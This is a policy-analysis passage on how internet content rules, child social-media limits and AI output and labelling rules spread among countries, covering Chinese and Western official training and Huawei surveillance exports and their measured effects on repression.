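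These governments also coordinated. In 2009 Russia, China and four Central Asian states signed an agreement on information security through the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a regional security body. It classed information harmful to a country's political system or moral and cultural life as a security threat, alongside attacks on computer networks. In 2011 the parliamentary assembly of the Commonwealth of Independent States, which links most of the former Soviet republics, adopted a non-binding model law on internet regulation. Similar laws may therefore come from a jointly negotiated text as well as from a neighbour's statute. Some rules also appeared elsewhere before Russia adopted its own. In 2010, five years before Russia's storage rule took effect, Belarus ordered companies serving its market to host their websites in the country.

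These governments often preferred to cite Western examples when explaining their laws in public. President Lukashenko of Belarus reportedly pointed to NetzDG and the German justice minister behind it. In 2020 Kyrgyzstan's government defended a bill on "manipulation of information" by citing examples from Germany, France and the United Kingdom, according to Mchangama and Alkiviadou, although Russia had passed two relevant laws the year before. The Kyrgyz president sent the bill back to parliament for a human rights review, but another version became law in 2021. Governments may cite Western laws because doing so makes their own easier to justify, so these citations don't establish where a law's text came from.

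### Laws against "fake news"

A ban on false information requires someone to decide what is true, which makes it riskier than a ban on threats or child abuse images. In April 2018 a Malaysian court convicted a man under the country's new Anti-Fake News Act for a YouTube video. He had said that police took 50 minutes to respond to a shooting, but the police said eight.

Malaysia and Belarus legislated against false information in 2018, Russia and Singapore in 2019, and Ethiopia in 2020. The timing suggests diffusion, but these governments also faced the same developments, including the worldwide argument about disinformation after the 2016 American election. The evidence for a link from Singapore to Nigeria, through Musa's bill, is much stronger. Cambodia's interior ministry said it had studied Singapore's law. But Cambodia had begun work on its cybercrime law in 2010, so Singapore could have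 influenced the text without prompting the project.

Courts, elections and presidents have stopped or slowed some of these laws. Malaysia repealed its act in December 2019, after a change of government and a failed first attempt at repeal. In Brazil, a senator described a proposed bill on false information as clearly inspired by NetzDG. The Senate approved the bill in 2020, but the lower house never passed it.

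### Minimum ages for social media

Australia passed a law in November 2024 that bars children under 16 from holding accounts on major social media platforms, and began applying it in December 2025. *Countries move to ban social media for children* (Ayobami, 2026) cites a count by the news agency AFP that by mid-September 2026 more than 20 countries had taken steps to restrict children's access, and seven had measures in force or due to start. *Growing list of countries move to ban social media for children*, from Hürriyet Daily News, lists five with restrictions in force in July. Many of the other countries taking steps are European, including Greece, Denmark and Sweden.

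Among developing countries, Malaysia's rule is closest to Australia's. Since 1 June 2026, platforms with at least eight million users in Malaysia have had to verify ages and stop under-16s from opening accounts, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *Malaysia bans social media accounts for children under 16 but questions remain* (2026). In November 2025, before Australia's rule took effect, Malaysia's communications minister said the country was studying Australia's method. Critics worried about data protection and surveillance because platforms have to check adults' ages as well as children's.

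Indonesia also restricts social media for under-16s, according to JawaPos' *Tak Hanya Indonesia, Ini Daftar 14 Negara yang Batasi Medsos untuk Anak*. It issued the underlying regulation in March 2025, when its drafters could have read Australia's law but not yet seen its effects.

Other developing countries rely on parents. Since March 2026 Brazil has required platforms to verify ages and link the accounts of under-16s to those of their parents. In Vietnam, parents must register children's accounts in their own names and supervise what the children read and post. Australia's example does not explain all of these rules. China has restricted minors' access in stages since 2019, long before Australia acted. Brazil's bill dated from 2022 and passed within weeks of an influencer's viral August 2025 video about the sexualisation of children.

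The evidence from Australia's social media ban is mixed. Meta had removed 1,536,000 accounts belonging to under-16s by December 2026, but regulators said that many teenagers still used social media, according to The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (2026). Data released in August had also suggested that teenagers were widely evading the ban. The United Arab Emirates announced a ban for under-15s the same month, and in September the European Commission proposed one for under-13s, with limited, supervised access until 15. The Commission's staged design may reflect some learning from Australia, but the pace of announcements suggests that most governments were responding more to public concern and to one another than to results.

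### China's rules for generative AI

Rules on AI output apply older ideas about platforms to companies whose systems generate text or images. China has the most detailed rules. Its interim measures on generative AI took effect in August 2023 and cover services offered to the public, so they do not apply to a company that uses a model only internally.

In China, a service must register before launch if regulators think it could shape public opinion or mobilise people (Chee, 2026, *What are the emerging regulations to rein in AI harms?*). The company assesses the service's security and files the results with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator. Training data must come from legal sources, and using personal information for training requires consent.

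The service must not produce prohibited content, which includes terrorism, ethnic discrimination, pornography, violence, fake or harmful information, and material that endangers national security. The measures also require output to reflect "core socialist values". If a provider finds illegal output, it must stop generating it, correct the model and report it. Developers have to build these limits into the service before launch, whereas NetzDG only required companies to respond to complaints.

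Separate labelling measures that took effect in September 2025 require both visible and hidden labels. Visible labels are ones people can see or hear, such as a mark on an image, a line of text or a spoken notice in a recording. Hidden labels are computer-readable entries in the file's metadata, the descriptive information stored with it. They record that the content is AI-generated, along with the company that made it and a reference number.

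Social media platforms must then check uploaded files for the hidden label. If they find one, they tell viewers that the content is AI-generated. If there is no label but the uploader says that AI made the file, they mark it as possibly AI-generated. If there is no label or statement from the uploader but they detect signs of AI, they mark it as suspected AI-generated content. A provider may supply a file without a visible label if the user requests this and accepts responsibility for labelling it, but must keep a record for at least six months.

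China also regulates AI companions. Chee reports that these services must remind users that they are not talking to a real person, interrupt long sessions and check users' ages. They may not offer minors intimate virtual relationships.

The EU's AI Act also requires labels on AI-generated content, including machine-readable marks, but does not link them to registration or a list of forbidden political content. A government could therefore copy China's labeling rules without its censorship rules, or the reverse.

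### Rules on synthetic media in four other countries

India amended its internet rules in February 2026 to cover "synthetically generated information", meaning audio or visual material that AI or other software makes or alters so that it seems real. Companies whose tools make such material must label it prominently and, where technically possible, embed permanent metadata. Large platforms must ask users whether an upload is synthetic and check the answer. They also have three hours to act on a removal order from a court or the government, down from 36.

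India's combination of visible labels, metadata, user declarations and platform checks is closer to China's system than to the EU's. But domestic events are the best-supported source of the rules. The ministry cited viral deepfakes when it explained its 2025 draft, and a deepfake video of the actress Rashmika Mandanna had caused a scandal in India in 2023. A drafter might also arrive at these four steps without a foreign model, because platforms have few other ways to identify synthetic material.

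Vietnam passed an AI law and a cybersecurity law on 10 December 2025. The AI law requires machine-readable marks on synthetic media, in wording close to the EU's. The National Assembly of Vietnam's *Law on Cybersecurity* (2025) forbids illegally using AI to impersonate another person's image, video or voice, or using it to create or spread other prohibited content, including propaganda against the state and distortions of history. The cybersecurity law, which took effect in July 2026, merges a 2018 statute on cybersecurity with a 2015 statute on information security, according to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Issues New Cybersecurity Law* (2025).

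Vietnam's 2025 law takes most of its prohibitions from the country's own 2018 act. That act banned insults to the people, the flag, the emblem, the anthem, great figures, leaders, famous people and national heroes, and the 2025 law repeats the list in the same order. It also adds some prohibitions, such as a ban on using new technology to forge people's voices. Companies must remove banned content within 24 hours of a request from the Ministry of Public Security, or within six hours in an emergency that threatens national security. The law also calls for a "national firewall system" to prevent cybersecurity threats. Vietnam's equipment and suppliers would be better evidence of Chinese influence than the word "firewall".

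Indonesia acted against AI output without a new AI law. Its first AI-specific text, a December 2023 ministerial circular on ethics, has no penalties, but a 2020 regulation requires online services to keep prohibited content off their systems. In January 2026, after users of the chatbot Grok made sexual images of real people without their consent, Indonesia became the first country to block it. Malaysia blocked it a day later, and may have been emulating Indonesia or simply responding to the same scandal. The EU's own ban in this area took effect almost a year after Indonesia's block.

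Ethiopia's 2020 law on hate speech and disinformation covers false speech that the speaker knew or should have known was false and that is highly likely to cause violence or public disturbance. It does not mention AI, but a deepfake of a politician calling for an attack could fall under it. Social media companies must remove such material within 24 hours of learning about it, but the law sets no penalty for those that do not. Violence between ethnic groups was the main domestic reason for the law. Mchangama and Alkiviadou report a suggestion that NetzDG "may have served as a model", but found no official reference to it.

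| | Rule | Synthetic media | Time to remove content | Best-supported source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Measures of 2023 and 2025 | Visible and hidden labels, banned output | At once, when the provider finds it | Domestic censorship rules |
| India | 2026 amendment to internet rules | Visible labels, metadata, user declarations | Three hours after an order | Domestic deepfake scandals |
| Vietnam | AI law and Cybersecurity Law, 2025 | Machine-readable marks, ban on illegal impersonation | 24 hours, or six in an emergency | EU for labels, 2018 law for bans |
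| Indonesia | 2020 internet regulation | General ban on prohibited content | 24 hours, or four if urgent | Domestic rules and the Grok scandal |
| Ethiopia | 2020 disinformation law | No specific rule | 24 hours | Domestic conflict, possibly NetzDG |

China's visible influence on these rules is much smaller than its early start might suggest. Governments may still have borrowed from it without saying so, since a democracy such as India would gain little by naming China as its model.

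### Why content rules become binding sooner

One explanation is that governments want to silence critics. The US organisation Freedom House rated only four of the 25 countries on Justitia's list free: France, the United Kingdom, Australia and Austria. But it rated only about a quarter of all the countries it assessed for internet freedom in 2019 free, so the list is only somewhat less free than that wider group. The desire for control explains much of what Russia, Venezuela and Vietnam banned, but not why Australia and Brazil also adopted binding rules quickly.

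Visible harm explains those cases better. Brazil's president signed a law on children online about six weeks after a viral video, while the country's AI bill was still a draft in mid-2026. Parents can see what an app shows their children, but few voters will see a faulty risk assessment of a recruitment system, and fewer still will see the results of a dangerous-capability test. However, a scandal can speed up a content law without improving it.

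Governments also have leverage over foreign companies that depend on local users, as Uruguay did with its law on platform work. Indonesia can block a social network with little burden on the state. But companies can threaten to leave, as a coalition including Google, Facebook and Apple did when Pakistan issued strict rules in 2020. The government then promised to consult on the rules again. Pakistan had more than 200 million people, so a smaller country would probably have even more trouble imposing such rules.

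Vietnam is the best test because its National Assembly passed both laws on the same day. The final AI law omits the draft's data-storage requirement for foreign providers, while the Cybersecurity Law requires foreign online services to store data in Vietnam and open a branch or representative office there. Many of the same American companies sell both kinds of service, so neither weak bargaining power nor a general wish to avoid trouble with Washington can by itself explain the gentler AI law.

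Different ministries will apply the two laws. The Ministry of Public Security already had a cybersecurity force, a 2018 law to build on and years of experience in demanding removals. An official said in 2020 that the success rate of takedown requests had risen in some areas from 20–30 per cent to 80–90 per cent. The science ministry had no comparable force for inspecting AI models. India and Indonesia similarly extended or reused rules that officials already enforced against platforms.

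The existing agencies are probably the most important factor, though governments built them partly out of a desire for control. This explanation would be wrong if countries without an established internet regulator adopted binding rules on AI output as quickly as those with one. Ethiopia's case is consistent with it so far. Its broadcasting authority had no experience beyond traditional media, and its only duty under the law was to report on whether social media companies were complying.

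## Training officials

Agencies that apply content rules need trained staff, and foreign governments often offer the training. Officials accept it readily because it commits their ministry to nothing, but that also makes it hard to connect a course with any rule that follows.

### Inside a Chinese course

China began training officials from developing countries with the UN Development Programme in 1981 and has run its own programme since 1998. *A Global South with Chinese characteristics*, a study by the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, collects the totals from Chinese government white papers. By these counts, China trained 49,148 people from 2010 to 2012 and more than 200,000, in around 7,000 courses, from 2013 to 2018, so the yearly average doubled from about 16,000 to about 33,000. The totals cover every subject, including farming, so they do not show how many officials studied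 internet regulation.

The study also uses 1,691 files from China's Ministry of Commerce, which describe 795 courses with 21,123 participants in 2021 and 2022. The courses probably took place online because of the pandemic.

Preparation starts about three months before a course, when the Chinese embassy in a chosen country learns of it. The embassy desk for the subject then selects and invites people. For example, the police attaché would invite local officers to a course run by China's Ministry of Public Security. The Chinese government pays for the courses as foreign aid and hired 111 institutes to teach them in these two years. Three-quarters of the courses lasted about two or three weeks, and organisers planned most of them for 25 people.

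Most courses require each participant to write a report beforehand on recent developments in the subject at home, their country's cooperation with other governments, and ideas for working with China. The Atlantic Council regards these reports as a reliable source of intelligence. They can help organisers learn what participants already know, but the information about other governments' projects is more useful for diplomacy than for teaching.

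Teaching consists mainly of lectures and site visits. Even courses on beekeeping and bamboo forestry open with a briefing on the Communist Party's reforms and management principles. A thirteen-day course on port management for Central and Eastern European countries covered fifteen topics, including at least two or three on subjects such as poverty reduction and China's handling of COVID-19.

The study sorts the 795 courses by content. About 25 per cent were "clearly authoritarian", because they included explicit lessons on practices such as administrative control over the media. Another 10 per cent included practices or technology that could help a government infringe personal freedom. The largest group, 35 per cent, covered subjects such as pest control and preschool education. The author assigned these labels from course outlines, not the lectures, so they reflect what organisers planned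 to teach. The study did not examine whether any government changed its rules afterwards.

The Ministry of Public Security also trains foreign police, so the commerce ministry's files don't cover all police training. At a police forum in September 2024, the public security minister, Wang Xiaohong, announced that China had trained 2,700 foreign officers in the past year and would train 3,000 in the next. Some of this training concerns the internet. In 2023 a Shanghai institute held a seminar for Tajikistan on combating cybercrime. That December, deputy ministers from China and Vietnam agreed on more training and equipment for fighting high-tech crime, according to ARTICLE 19 (2025). A month later the two police ministries signed a memorandum on sharing experience in dealing with people who defame the party and state online, so their cooperation against online crime extends to political speech.

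### Western and multilateral courses

The Council of Europe runs its cybercrime training from an office in Bucharest, mostly with EU money. It teaches judges, prosecutors and police officers how to collect electronic evidence and use it in court. It also trains local instructors, so that a country's judicial academy can repeat the course on its own. Interpol helps with the police courses. A government can also ask the Bucharest office to comment on a draft law, which makes it easier for a course to lead to legislation.

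China is not unusual in using courses to promote its own system or industries. The United States has run International Law Enforcement Academies since 1995, when it opened the first in Budapest. Its Telecommunications Training Institute has offered free courses to communications officials from developing countries since 1982. American companies help to teach them, so a regulator who attends may hear about the American approach from firms that hope to do business in the regulator's country.

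The courses differ in what they teach. The Budapest Convention requires safeguards on police powers, and anyone can read the treaty and the official guidance on it. Outsiders know little about the content of Chinese lectures, but the outlines that have become public include lessons on controlling the media.

The Council of Europe also has trouble proving that its courses have an effect. Its largest projects have concentrated on countries that had already shown an interest in joining the convention and might have reformed their laws anyway.

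### The Freedom House claim

The best-known claim that Chinese training changes foreign laws comes from *The Rise of Digital Authoritarianism* (Shahbaz, 2018), Freedom House's survey of internet freedom. The survey reported that Chinese officials had held trainings or seminars on new media or information management with representatives of 36 of the 65 countries it covered. In November 2017, for example, officials from countries in China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme attended a two-week seminar on "cyberspace management". They toured a company that sold tools for monitoring negative public opinion in real time.

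Shahbaz was cautious about linking such seminars to legislation. He wrote that it is not always clear what happens at them, but noted that Vietnamese officials attended a training in April 2017 and that a cybersecurity law closely resembling China's followed in 2018. He cited no seminar for Uganda or Tanzania, but wrote that "increased activity by Chinese companies and officials in Africa" came before restrictive cybercrime and media laws in both countries.

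The claim became broader as others repeated it. Defense One (2018), a US defence news site, wrote that, according to Freedom House, cybersecurity laws closely resembling China's had usually followed the seminars, including in Uganda and Tanzania. Shahbaz had named one such law, in Vietnam, and had not described the African laws as copies of China's.

The African cases are weaker still. Tanzania passed its cybercrime act in 2015, two years before the period that Shahbaz covered, and based it on the southern African model law. He was probably referring to Tanzania's 2018 regulations on online content. Uganda's government announced plans for a social media monitoring centre in June 2017 and reportedly asked China for technical help with "preventing social media abuse", according to Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2018* (2018). If that report is right, the government already wanted more control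 and turned to China for technical help.

Testing whether the training had an effect would require comparing the 36 countries that took part with the other 29, and Freedom House did not publish such a comparison. If ten of the 36 and eight of the 29 had passed restrictive cybersecurity laws, for example, the rate would be 28 per cent in both groups, and the training would have made no visible difference. Even a higher rate among the 36 might only mean that China invites governments that already favour controls.

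### Vietnam's law beside China's

Vietnam deserves the most attention because a specific course preceded a law with a clear Chinese counterpart. However, the April training cannot have given Vietnam the idea of legislating, because work on the law had already begun. According to *Vietnam's Cybersecurity Draft Law*, a late 2017 article in the magazine The Vietnamese, the National Assembly put a cybersecurity law on its agenda in July 2016, and the Ministry of Public Security set up a drafting team in late March 2017.

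The course could still have influenced the Vietnamese draft, because the ministry sent its proposal to the government only in June 2017 and revised the draft several times. However, the drafters did not need a course to study the Chinese law, because China had published a first draft in July 2015 and passed the final version in November 2016. To find out what the course added, a researcher would need the list of participants and copies of the Vietnamese draft from before and after April 2017.

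The article calls the ministry's fourth draft almost identical to the Chinese law but stresses that there is no proof of copying, since two states with the same political system might well choose the same tools. The ministry had told the government that it studied the laws of China, Japan, the Czech Republic, South Korea and the United States.

| | China's law of 2016 | Vietnam's draft of 2017 | Vietnam's rules by the end of 2024 |
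|---|---|---|---|
| Protected systems | "Critical information infrastructure", such as energy, finance and transport | Similar, plus areas such as medicine, chemicals and the environment | Kept in the 2018 law |
| Banned content | Includes inciting subversion, separatism, and false information that disrupts the economy or social order | Includes propaganda against the state and inciting mass protests | Kept in the 2018 law |
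| Real names | Providers must check users' identities | Providers must refuse service to users who withhold true details | Social networks must verify users by phone number or identity card |
| Local data storage | Operators of critical infrastructure | Foreign telecoms and internet companies | Foreign companies exempt if they obey requests for removals and user data |

Some of these parallels are weaker evidence than they look. The Czech cybersecurity act of 2014 also protects "critical information infrastructure", so Vietnam could have taken that idea from a European law. The ban on anti-state propaganda carries over from Vietnam's own criminal law. Real-name registration is more distinctive, and Vietnamese officials had been discussing China's version for years.

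The two texts differ most on data storage. China's requirement applies to operators of critical infrastructure, while Vietnam's draft applied to foreign internet companies in general. China blocks Facebook and Google and has domestic replacements, but Vietnam allows both, so its government had more reason to seek legal power over them.

*Comparative Cybersecurity Law in Socialist Asia* (Bui and Lee, Vanderbilt Journal of Transnational Law, 2023), the fullest academic comparison, concludes that the Chinese law did spread directly to Vietnam. It attributes the similarities partly to this "immediate diffusion", but more deeply to features the two countries share. Both are socialist states that treat threats to the ruling party as threats to security, law as an instrument of the state, and rights, including digital rights, as something the state defines. On this account, Vietnam would probably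 have written a similar law without China's, though the Chinese text made the work easier and supplied some of the content.

Bui and Lee also found that the laws differ on sovereignty. Chinese law asserts sovereignty over cyberspace, which fits the country's closed network and its belief in a distinctively Chinese path. Vietnam's law, whose drafters drew on laws from around the world, refers to a "national cyberspace". Vietnam has to tolerate some internet freedom because it has neither a filtering system like China's Great Firewall nor strong domestic platforms.

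ARTICLE 19 disagrees, and calls cyber sovereignty the foundation of Vietnam's internet governance. It cites a 2014 decision by the prime minister that uses the term, a 2021 conference on it attended by three Politburo members, and a 2022 book on it by Tô Lâm, then minister of public security and now leader of the Communist Party. The two findings are compatible if Vietnamese officials have adopted China's vocabulary without building a network like China's. The 2022 decree that exempted foreign companies from storing data locally is an example of this compromise. Vietnam's 2025 Cybersecurity Law may bring its network closer to China's, since it calls for a national firewall.

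### Agreements and courses in three countries

ARTICLE 19, which campaigns for free expression, wrote its 2025 report to help people resist Chinese digital norms. The report's record of agreements, visits and courses is valuable, but its conclusions about influence often rest on little more than similarities between rules.

Documents from Vietnam support its argument. A propaganda official, Nguyễn Thế Kỷ, presented China's internet laws as a model in a party magazine in 2010. The following year the party newspaper analysed China's rules on real names, content and firewalls. These articles appeared six or seven years before the 2017 training, so the party was learning about China's rules from its own reading at least as early as from any course that ARTICLE 19 or Freedom House describes. The report mistakenly says that Trần Đại Quang, the police minister who later became president, quoted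 a 2018 speech by Xi Jinping in a book published in 2015. The line he quoted, that there is no national security without cybersecurity, comes from a 2014 speech.

Indonesia's links with China are mostly technical. In 2017 Indonesia and six other Southeast Asian countries attended a seminar in Qingdao on responding to cyberattacks. Indonesia and China's national emergency response team then signed a memorandum that covered training and stressed respect for cyber sovereignty. In 2021 Indonesia's cybersecurity agency reached another agreement with the Cyberspace Administration of China, which also oversees censorship. Huawei has trained the Indonesian agency's staff in incident response and 5G network security, and has worked with the president's office on a five-year course for 100,000 officials.

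ARTICLE 19 cites Indonesia's 2022 data protection law, which it sees as a step towards cyber sovereignty, as evidence that these contacts changed policy. It concedes that the law also follows a worldwide trend and responds partly to threats from China. The law's structure owes much to the GDPR. Indonesia also has strict content rules, but the 2020 regulation came before the 2021 agreement. A seminar on emergency response may well have improved emergency response, but that effect of assistance would not be a transfer of Chinese censorship.

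ARTICLE 19's weakest claim is that Pakistan's Prevention of Electronic Crimes Act borrows heavily from China's Cybersecurity Law. Pakistan passed its act in August 2016, three months before China passed its law, and a version of the bill had cleared a parliamentary committee in April 2015, before China published its first draft. The features the two laws share may also have come from elsewhere. For example, Pakistan requires service providers to keep data for at least a year, and a 2006 EU directive required between six months and two years. China's influence is easier to document in later equipment, such as Pakistan's upgraded filtering system.

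Pakistan has also turned to China on AI. In a joint statement, it welcomed the Global AI Governance Initiative, a set of principles that Xi announced in 2023. Its draft AI policy includes a Sino-Pakistani research centre with partners in Guangdong and Shenzhen. ARTICLE 19 concludes that Pakistan appears to be adopting Chinese-style AI standards, but the joint statement and research partnership do not show which duties Pakistan will impose on developers.

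### Courses on AI

China has extended its training programme to AI. In September 2024 its foreign minister, Wang Yi, announced a capacity-building plan that included ten workshops for developing countries by the end of 2025. In July 2026 Xi offered 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars over the next five years, according to Xinhua's *China to provide 5,000 AI training opportunities for developing countries* (2026). He also promised to work with regional bodies such as ASEAN and the African Union to develop centres for applying AI, and to help 30 countries use a Chinese weather-warning system.

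The number of places is modest at 1,000 a year, about 3 per cent of the number of people China trained annually in all subjects between 2013 and 2018. Huawei's plan for Indonesian officials alone is twenty times as large. If China spread the places evenly over some 130 developing countries, each would get seven or eight a year. Even so, a few places could matter in a ministry where two or three people deal with AI. Xinhua's account includes neither a budget nor a syllabus.

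Xi spoke at the launch of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had proposed a year earlier. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. They included Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Yicai's *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026) reported that eight more, including Vietnam, Tanzania and Iran, signed by the end of that month. By November there were 38 founding members, according to Cao and Sun's *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026).

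WAICO is not yet operating. In August it had not yet settled its leadership and governance, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), a European newsletter on Chinese standards. China's legislature approved the founding agreement on 6 November, making China the first member to ratify it, according to Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026). Three days later the foreign ministry said China was still working to get the organisation running.

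Sun and Zhou (2026) reported for China's state news agency, in *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作*, that the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) has three priorities. The first is capacity building through policy exchanges, technical cooperation, staff training and joint research. The second is to match countries that need AI with suppliers and encourage open-source projects, and the third is to support the UN's role in AI governance. Sun and Zhou wrote that membership will not affect a country's cooperation with other partners or place unnecessary limits on its AI development.

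WAICO membership is therefore a poor guide to which rules a country will adopt. Among its members, Kazakhstan and Vietnam have AI laws with European-style risk levels, and Brazil and Ethiopia have European-style bills. A government can accept Chinese training and still use European legal categories, and doing both makes sense for a ministry short of money and staff.

Western governments and the UN group less of their training under one name. In 2023 Britain committed £38 million to an £80 million programme, mainly in Africa, with partners including Canada and the Gates Foundation. The programme funds research, fellowships and policy work. In September 2024 the US State Department announced a partnership worth more than $100 million with eight technology companies, but the Trump administration has since closed the country's main aid agency and put more effort into exporting American AI. The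 EU has worked partly through UNESCO, helping to pay for its readiness assessments. The UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution on AI capacity building in 2024, and António Guterres, the secretary-general, has called for a voluntary fund of $3 billion.

None of these programmes is mainly about frontier safety. WAICO's founding agreement aims for AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), but its announced priorities do not include testing models for dangerous capabilities, protecting their weights or reporting incidents. A Chinese course could cover these subjects, but no syllabus is public. The Western programmes, like UNESCO's assessments, concentrate on research, skills and uses of AI.

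The international network of government AI safety institutes, which began work in November 2024, is the closest thing to practical training in testing. Its members test models together and compare their methods. Kenya, the only African member, took part in a 2025 exercise that tested models' safeguards in ten languages, including Kiswahili. Officials who have run such a test know what to ask of a developer that reports its own results. But the network had only ten founding members, and all except Kenya were high-income countries or the EU.

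## Network and surveillance equipment sold as a package

Companies that sell surveillance equipment usually train the officials who will run it, so a government can learn methods of network control as part of a purchase. These packages can change what police and regulators do even if parliament passes no law. Their effects are easier to study than those of seminars for officials, because many contracts have a known date and price.

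### What a package contains

"Safe city" systems send footage from street cameras to a police command centre and often include facial recognition software. Huawei began marketing them abroad in 2010, and ZTE, a smaller Chinese rival, followed several years later. *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship* (Carter and Carter, 2025) describes systems of very different sizes. Uganda's president received one for Kampala in 2015 with 20 cameras at ten points. In February 2017, during a crisis in its English-speaking regions, Cameroon announced a Huawei contract for 1,500 cameras, 2,000 portable listening devices and nine command centres.

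Huawei also builds telephone and internet networks, which generally include equipment for deep packet inspection. An ordinary router reads the address on each data packet and passes it on. Deep packet inspection also examines the contents and pattern of the traffic, so an operator can tell when someone is using a particular app and slow or block it. Encryption hides the message but often not the name of the site. Researchers cited by Carter and Carter found this Huawei equipment in 72 countries and documented its use for censorship in at least 18.

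The equipment often comes with financing. China's state-owned Exim Bank lends on preferential terms, and state subsidies help Huawei charge up to 30 per cent less than its competitors. In 2009 Huawei extended $300 million in credit to Indonesia's state-owned telephone company.

The supplier's staff may then help run the system. In 2018 Ugandan police wanted to monitor Bobi Wine, a musician who had become a leading opponent of the president. The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei engineers, who shared an office with the police, helped them read his encrypted messages and track his phone. Huawei rejected the report.

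Uganda's constitution had guaranteed privacy since 1995. According to Carter and Carter, the government ignored laws that forbade this surveillance and passed new ones that gave it more latitude. While a copied statute can go unenforced for years, an equipment package can change what officials do before the law changes, or without the law ever changing.

### How many safe cities there are

The highest published counts of safe cities are several times the lowest. Carter and Carter quote one count from Huawei, one from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank, and two from a 2022 book by the journalists Josh Chin and Liza Lin. Carter and Carter's own data come from AidData, a research lab at an American university that records Chinese development finance.

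| Source of count | Date | What it covers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 2017 | Huawei "smart city" surveillance | 40 countries |
| ASPI | 2018 | Huawei surveillance systems | At least 230 cities in 90 countries |
| Chin and Lin | 2019 | Huawei safe cities | 700 cities in more than 100 countries |
| Chin and Lin | 2019 | ZTE safe cities | 160 cities in 45 countries |
| AidData | 2000–2017 | Huawei projects of every kind | 153 projects in 64 countries |

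The ASPI figure and the later Huawei figure probably use different definitions, because otherwise the company would have added 470 cities in about a year, or nine a week. "Smart city" can mean traffic management as well as policing, and some counts may include pilots and small installations. Country totals also don't reflect the size of projects, since Cameroon's nine command centres and Kampala's 20 cameras each add one country.

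The sources also err in different ways. A company selling these systems has reason to overcount them. Outside researchers depend on public evidence and miss secret contracts. In Mauritius, for example, Huawei's contract required the police and the telephone company to invoke confidentiality when civil society groups asked about the project. AidData probably misses systems that cities paid for from their own budgets, and it includes projects unrelated to cameras, such as university training. Its total is therefore a poor count of safe cities, but researchers can use its dates and values in a statistical test.

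### What changed after countries bought from Huawei

The 153 projects in AidData's records were worth roughly $1.6 billion. Carter and Carter found that contracts went mainly to populous countries, low-income countries (where Huawei's prices matter most), and countries that already received Chinese aid. They found no evidence that autocracies were more likely to buy than democracies once they took these factors into account, or that natural resources or coup attempts made a difference.

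The raw totals are less clear. Democracies received about 55 per cent of the money, but without Indonesia, the largest recipient at $391 million, autocracies received nearly 70 per cent. Facial recognition followed a different pattern. Carter and Carter cite an earlier version of work on AI exports by the economists Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025), who found that Chinese facial recognition went disproportionately to non-democracies with a history of unrest.

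To estimate the effect of a contract, Carter and Carter had to work out what each buyer would have done without one. Comparing buyers with other countries directly would mislead, because buyers were poorer and more populous to begin with. Their method, generalized synthetic control, builds the missing comparison in three steps:

1. It uses countries that bought nothing to find shared trends, such as a worldwide rise in internet shutdowns.
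2. It uses each buyer's record before the contract, covering at least five years, to estimate how closely that country followed each trend.
3. It projects the buyer's path into the years after the contract and subtracts the projection from what happened.

If a country's projected filtering score is 0.5 and its actual score is 0.9, the estimated effect for that year is 0.4. Carter and Carter averaged these differences over countries and years, adjusting for protests, coups, elections, income and access to electricity.

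The scores come from V-Dem, a research project that asks experts to rate political conditions in each country. The experts judged how often a government blocks political websites and shuts down the internet, how thoroughly it monitors political posts on social media, and how likely it is to arrest people for those posts. Higher scores mean more repression. The table gives the results for contracts worth at least $1 million. The last column compares the effect ten years after the contract with the gap between the average autocracy and the average democracy.

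| Outcome | Average effect in autocracies | Average effect in democracies | Effect in autocracies after ten years, as a share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.40 | 0.08 | Nearly 25% |
| Shutdowns | 0.43 | −0.13 | About 35% |
| Social media monitoring | 0.40 | 0.20 | Nearly 20% |
| Arrests for online content | 0.21 | −0.18 | About 11% |

All four effects are statistically significant in autocracies, but none is in democracies. Larger contracts mostly had larger effects. In autocracies, the effect on filtering rose from 0.28 for contracts of at least $250,000 to 0.48 for those of at least $10 million.

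Carter and Carter put the average effect on filtering, shutdowns and monitoring at 20 to 25 per cent of the gap between autocracies and democracies, and the effect on arrests at about 10 per cent. For filtering, that range fits only the largest contracts. The average autocracy scored 0.94 and the average democracy −1.28, a gap of 2.22. An effect of 0.48 is 22 per cent of that gap, but an effect of 0.28 is only 13 per cent.

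### Objections to the Huawei result

The estimated effects of the contracts differ sharply between autocracies and democracies for shutdowns, but only slightly for monitoring. For contracts of at least $250,000, the estimated effect on monitoring was 0.28 in autocracies and 0.21 in democracies, and the margins of error are wide enough that the two could be equal. There is therefore little evidence that democracies avoided an increase in monitoring.

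Some countries that appear to have bought nothing probably had confidential contracts, which makes buyers and non-buyers look more alike. Carter and Carter therefore treat their estimates for autocracies as a minimum. But hidden contracts would also shrink any effect in democracies, so their finding of no effect there is less certain.

A leader who has decided to crack down may order equipment and tighten controls in the same year. The method would then count the tighter controls as an effect of the contract, even though both resulted from the decision. Carter and Carter hid some of the years before each contract from their model and found that it could predict them, so repression was probably not already rising unusually fast before the contracts. This check cannot detect a decision made at the same time as the purchase.

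Two further tests make other explanations less likely. Growth in internet access and broadband had no such effect on repression, so the result is not simply due to more people going online. Chinese aid and weapons had no such effect either, so the experts do not seem to have marked countries down merely for being close to China. But Carter and Carter did not compare Huawei with a Western supplier of similar equipment, so the result cannot show that Chinese equipment is more harmful than the same equipment from Canada or Germany.

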